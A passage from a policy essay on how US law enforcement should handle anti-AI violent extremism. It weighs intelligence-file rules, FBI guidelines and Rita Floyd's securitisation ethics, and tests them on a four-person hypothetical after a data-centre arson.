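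The regulation on files leaves a similar gap. It mainly covers information on particular people and organisations, so a bulletin about hostility to technology that names nobody probably falls outside it. NCIRC's *1993 Revision and Commentary* (1993) also excludes some analytical work that officials don't store or exchange. That exclusion would cover an analyst's notes, but hardly a bulletin that a fusion centre emails across a state.

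Caveats may do little to keep dissent separate from violent threats. An FBI report from January 2026, described in Truthout's *FBI Report Describes Graffiti as a Tactic of “Anarchist Violent Extremists”*, lists anti-capitalist graffiti as a possible sign of coming violence, along with acquiring materials for a bomb. The FBI warned that the signs might include constitutionally protected activities and that no one sign should be the sole basis for deciding that someone is a criminal. A fusion centre in Washington State then circulated the report with tags including "terrorism" and "ISIS".

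Agencies could close much of this gap by applying the regulation's rule on political views to bulletins. Analysts would list only crimes, threats and preparations for violence as warning signs, and would put any lawful event that police need to know about in a separate notice. Philadelphia's analysts would then have to remove complaints about utility bills from their list of warning signs.

### What agencies could do instead

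Lubrano proposes a four-part response. Researchers and officials should seek a clear understanding of the threat, starting with better data on past attacks. Companies and governments should make infrastructure resilient, with enough redundancy that one failure doesn't cause a wider breakdown. They should also protect the people most likely to be targeted. Everyone involved should engage with lawful critics while the authorities break up violent networks.

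The pillar on infrastructure carries the least risk of stifling debate, because a backup power line protects against any saboteur without anyone having to guess who that will be. Guarding people is nearly as safe, but Lubrano wants businesses, universities and government agencies to share intelligence to do it. Companies could then pass off their critics as threats, so the shared information should cover threats, not opponents.

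Engaging critics requires officials to distinguish radical aims from violent methods. The Lowy Institute gives the example of Anti-Tech Revolution, a movement that wants to dismantle the technological system by legal, non-violent means. Its goal is close to that of the extremists Lubrano studies and far more drastic than an AI treaty. Police would leave the movement alone if they looked at conduct, but would probably investigate it first if they looked for ideology.

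Rita Floyd, whose test for whether securitisation has succeeded leaves out the audience, has also asked when it is morally justified. She set out three conditions in a 2011 article:

- The threat is existential, and is real whether or not anyone has noticed it.
- The thing under threat deserves protection because it serves human well-being.
- The response is appropriate to the threat, and the people who order it sincerely mean to address it.

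Her 2019 book, *The Morality of Security*, develops these into a longer theory modelled on the ethics of war. It adds, among other things, that securitisation should have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives and should respect certain human rights.

The phrase "anti-tech violent extremism" in the New York assessment doesn't suspend anyone's rights, so these conditions matter only if officials use it to justify exceptional measures. Such measures would meet the conditions poorly. Attackers have endangered the lives of a few people, who deserve protection, but the known cases don't threaten the survival of American society. An AI company's lead over its competitors has a much weaker claim to protection than a life does. Treating fear of AI as a warning sign also extends the response to people who threaten nobody. Ordinary law is a less harmful alternative, and prosecutors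 have already used it to charge the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home.

The same conditions could support emergency action against AI itself. A system likely to kill most of humanity would easily meet the first two, and the dispute would be over how likely that is and whether emergency powers would help. Under Floyd's theory, anyone who wants exceptional powers, including AI's critics, must show that the danger is real, a requirement the Copenhagen School leaves out.

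Desecuritisation here would mean handling the violence as crime and the disagreement as politics. Prosecutors would charge arsonists with arson, and police would guard a councillor who receives threats. The council would hear residents' concerns about water and electricity, and Congress would debate whether to limit the most powerful AI systems. Critics would still lose many of these arguments. The Lowy Institute notes that the Luddites first sought negotiation and regulation, and that some began breaking machines only after those efforts repeatedly failed. So hearings that can't change a decision may do little good.

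### Four people, and what each test permits

Suppose the police learn of four people after an arson attack on a data centre. A researcher has published an estimate that AI has a 40% chance of causing human extinction, and calls for a treaty. A protester sat in front of the data centre's gate for an hour and refused to move. A forum user wrote that the arsonist is a hero and that he hopes others will follow. A man has collected a rifle, petrol, bottles, an executive's home address and notes on when she leaves for work.

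| Question | Researcher | Protester | Forum user | Man with weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it incitement? | No | No | Almost certainly not | No, he has urged nobody |
| Is it a true threat? | No | No | Probably not | Only if he has expressed one |
| May police keep a shared intelligence file? | No | Perhaps on the trespass, not on her views | Probably not | Yes |
| May the FBI open an assessment? | Not just to monitor her opinion | Unlikely, as trespass is usually a local matter | Yes, to check for a plan | Yes |
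| May the FBI investigate further? | No | Not without a federal crime or security threat | Open to dispute | Yes |
| Would Floyd's conditions justify exceptional measures? | No | No | No | No, ordinary law is enough |

The tests give the same result for the researcher. The FBI could properly contact her only as a potential target of an attack, since the guidelines also allow agents to identify potential victims.

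They also agree about the protester, once the police separate her act from her cause. The police can arrest her for trespass, as they would if she had blocked the gate in support of the data centre. A shared file on a single peaceful blockade would be hard to justify, because the regulation restricts funding to systems that deal with significant threats to the population.

The easiest case is a man who has a rifle, petrol, an executive's address and notes on the executive's movements, even if he has never mentioned AI. A rifle is often legal and the address may be public, but together these items give police good reason to suspect a planned attack. If he has assembled a firebomb, possessing it is probably already a federal crime.

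The tests give different results for the forum user. He hasn't told anyone to act now or said that he will act himself, so he has probably committed no crime. Approving of an arson attack also isn't enough for reasonable suspicion that he was involved in one, which should keep him out of a shared file. But the FBI can still open an assessment to find out whether he is planning something or knows the arsonist. Supervisors might disagree about whether the post also indicates a possible crime and so justifies a preliminary investigation.

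It seems reasonable for agents to look briefly at his public posts to check whether he has named a target, asked how to make a firebomb or arranged to meet anyone. If he told an angry crowd outside the gate to burn it down now, he could be guilty of incitement. If he wrote to the executive that her house was next, he could be guilty of making a threat.

The bigger problem is that a ten-minute check could leave a lasting record even when agents find nothing. Under the Justice Department guidelines, the FBI keeps and shares information from every stage of its work for intelligence purposes, even if it doesn't help a particular investigation. The early check would be much easier to defend if agents had to delete the record unless they found a threat or preparation for violence.

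### Whether waiting for conduct is too late

The main objection to these tests is that an attacker may do nothing suspicious until it is too late to stop him. A large bomb plot takes months and often several people, but someone can buy petrol and reach an executive's house in an afternoon. The Justice Department guidelines use this argument to defend assessments, saying that the FBI can't just wait for leads and that it is better to interrupt a crime early than to let it happen.

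The objection holds for attacks that need little preparation. But conduct also includes threatening someone, watching a house, seeking a weapon and asking others to help, and police can look into any of these without waiting for a finished crime. Even the Justice Department's older, stricter guidelines recognised that the FBI must sometimes investigate before a crime occurs, so long as it doesn't rely solely on protected activity.

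Looking at beliefs earlier would give police little extra warning, because worry about AI is far too common to narrow the search. Officers who follow up thousands of worried people also have less time for the one buying petrol for an attack. Daniel Moreno-Gama's reported remark about "Luigi'ing" chief executives was a far better lead than his fear of extinction, because it was about killing people.

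It might not have been enough, because many people have joked about Luigi Mangione, and an agent who checked this remark might have found nothing more and moved on. Any test that leaves lawful opinion alone will miss some attackers. Guards, strong gates and backup power are worth paying for partly because they can limit the harm from someone the police never noticed.
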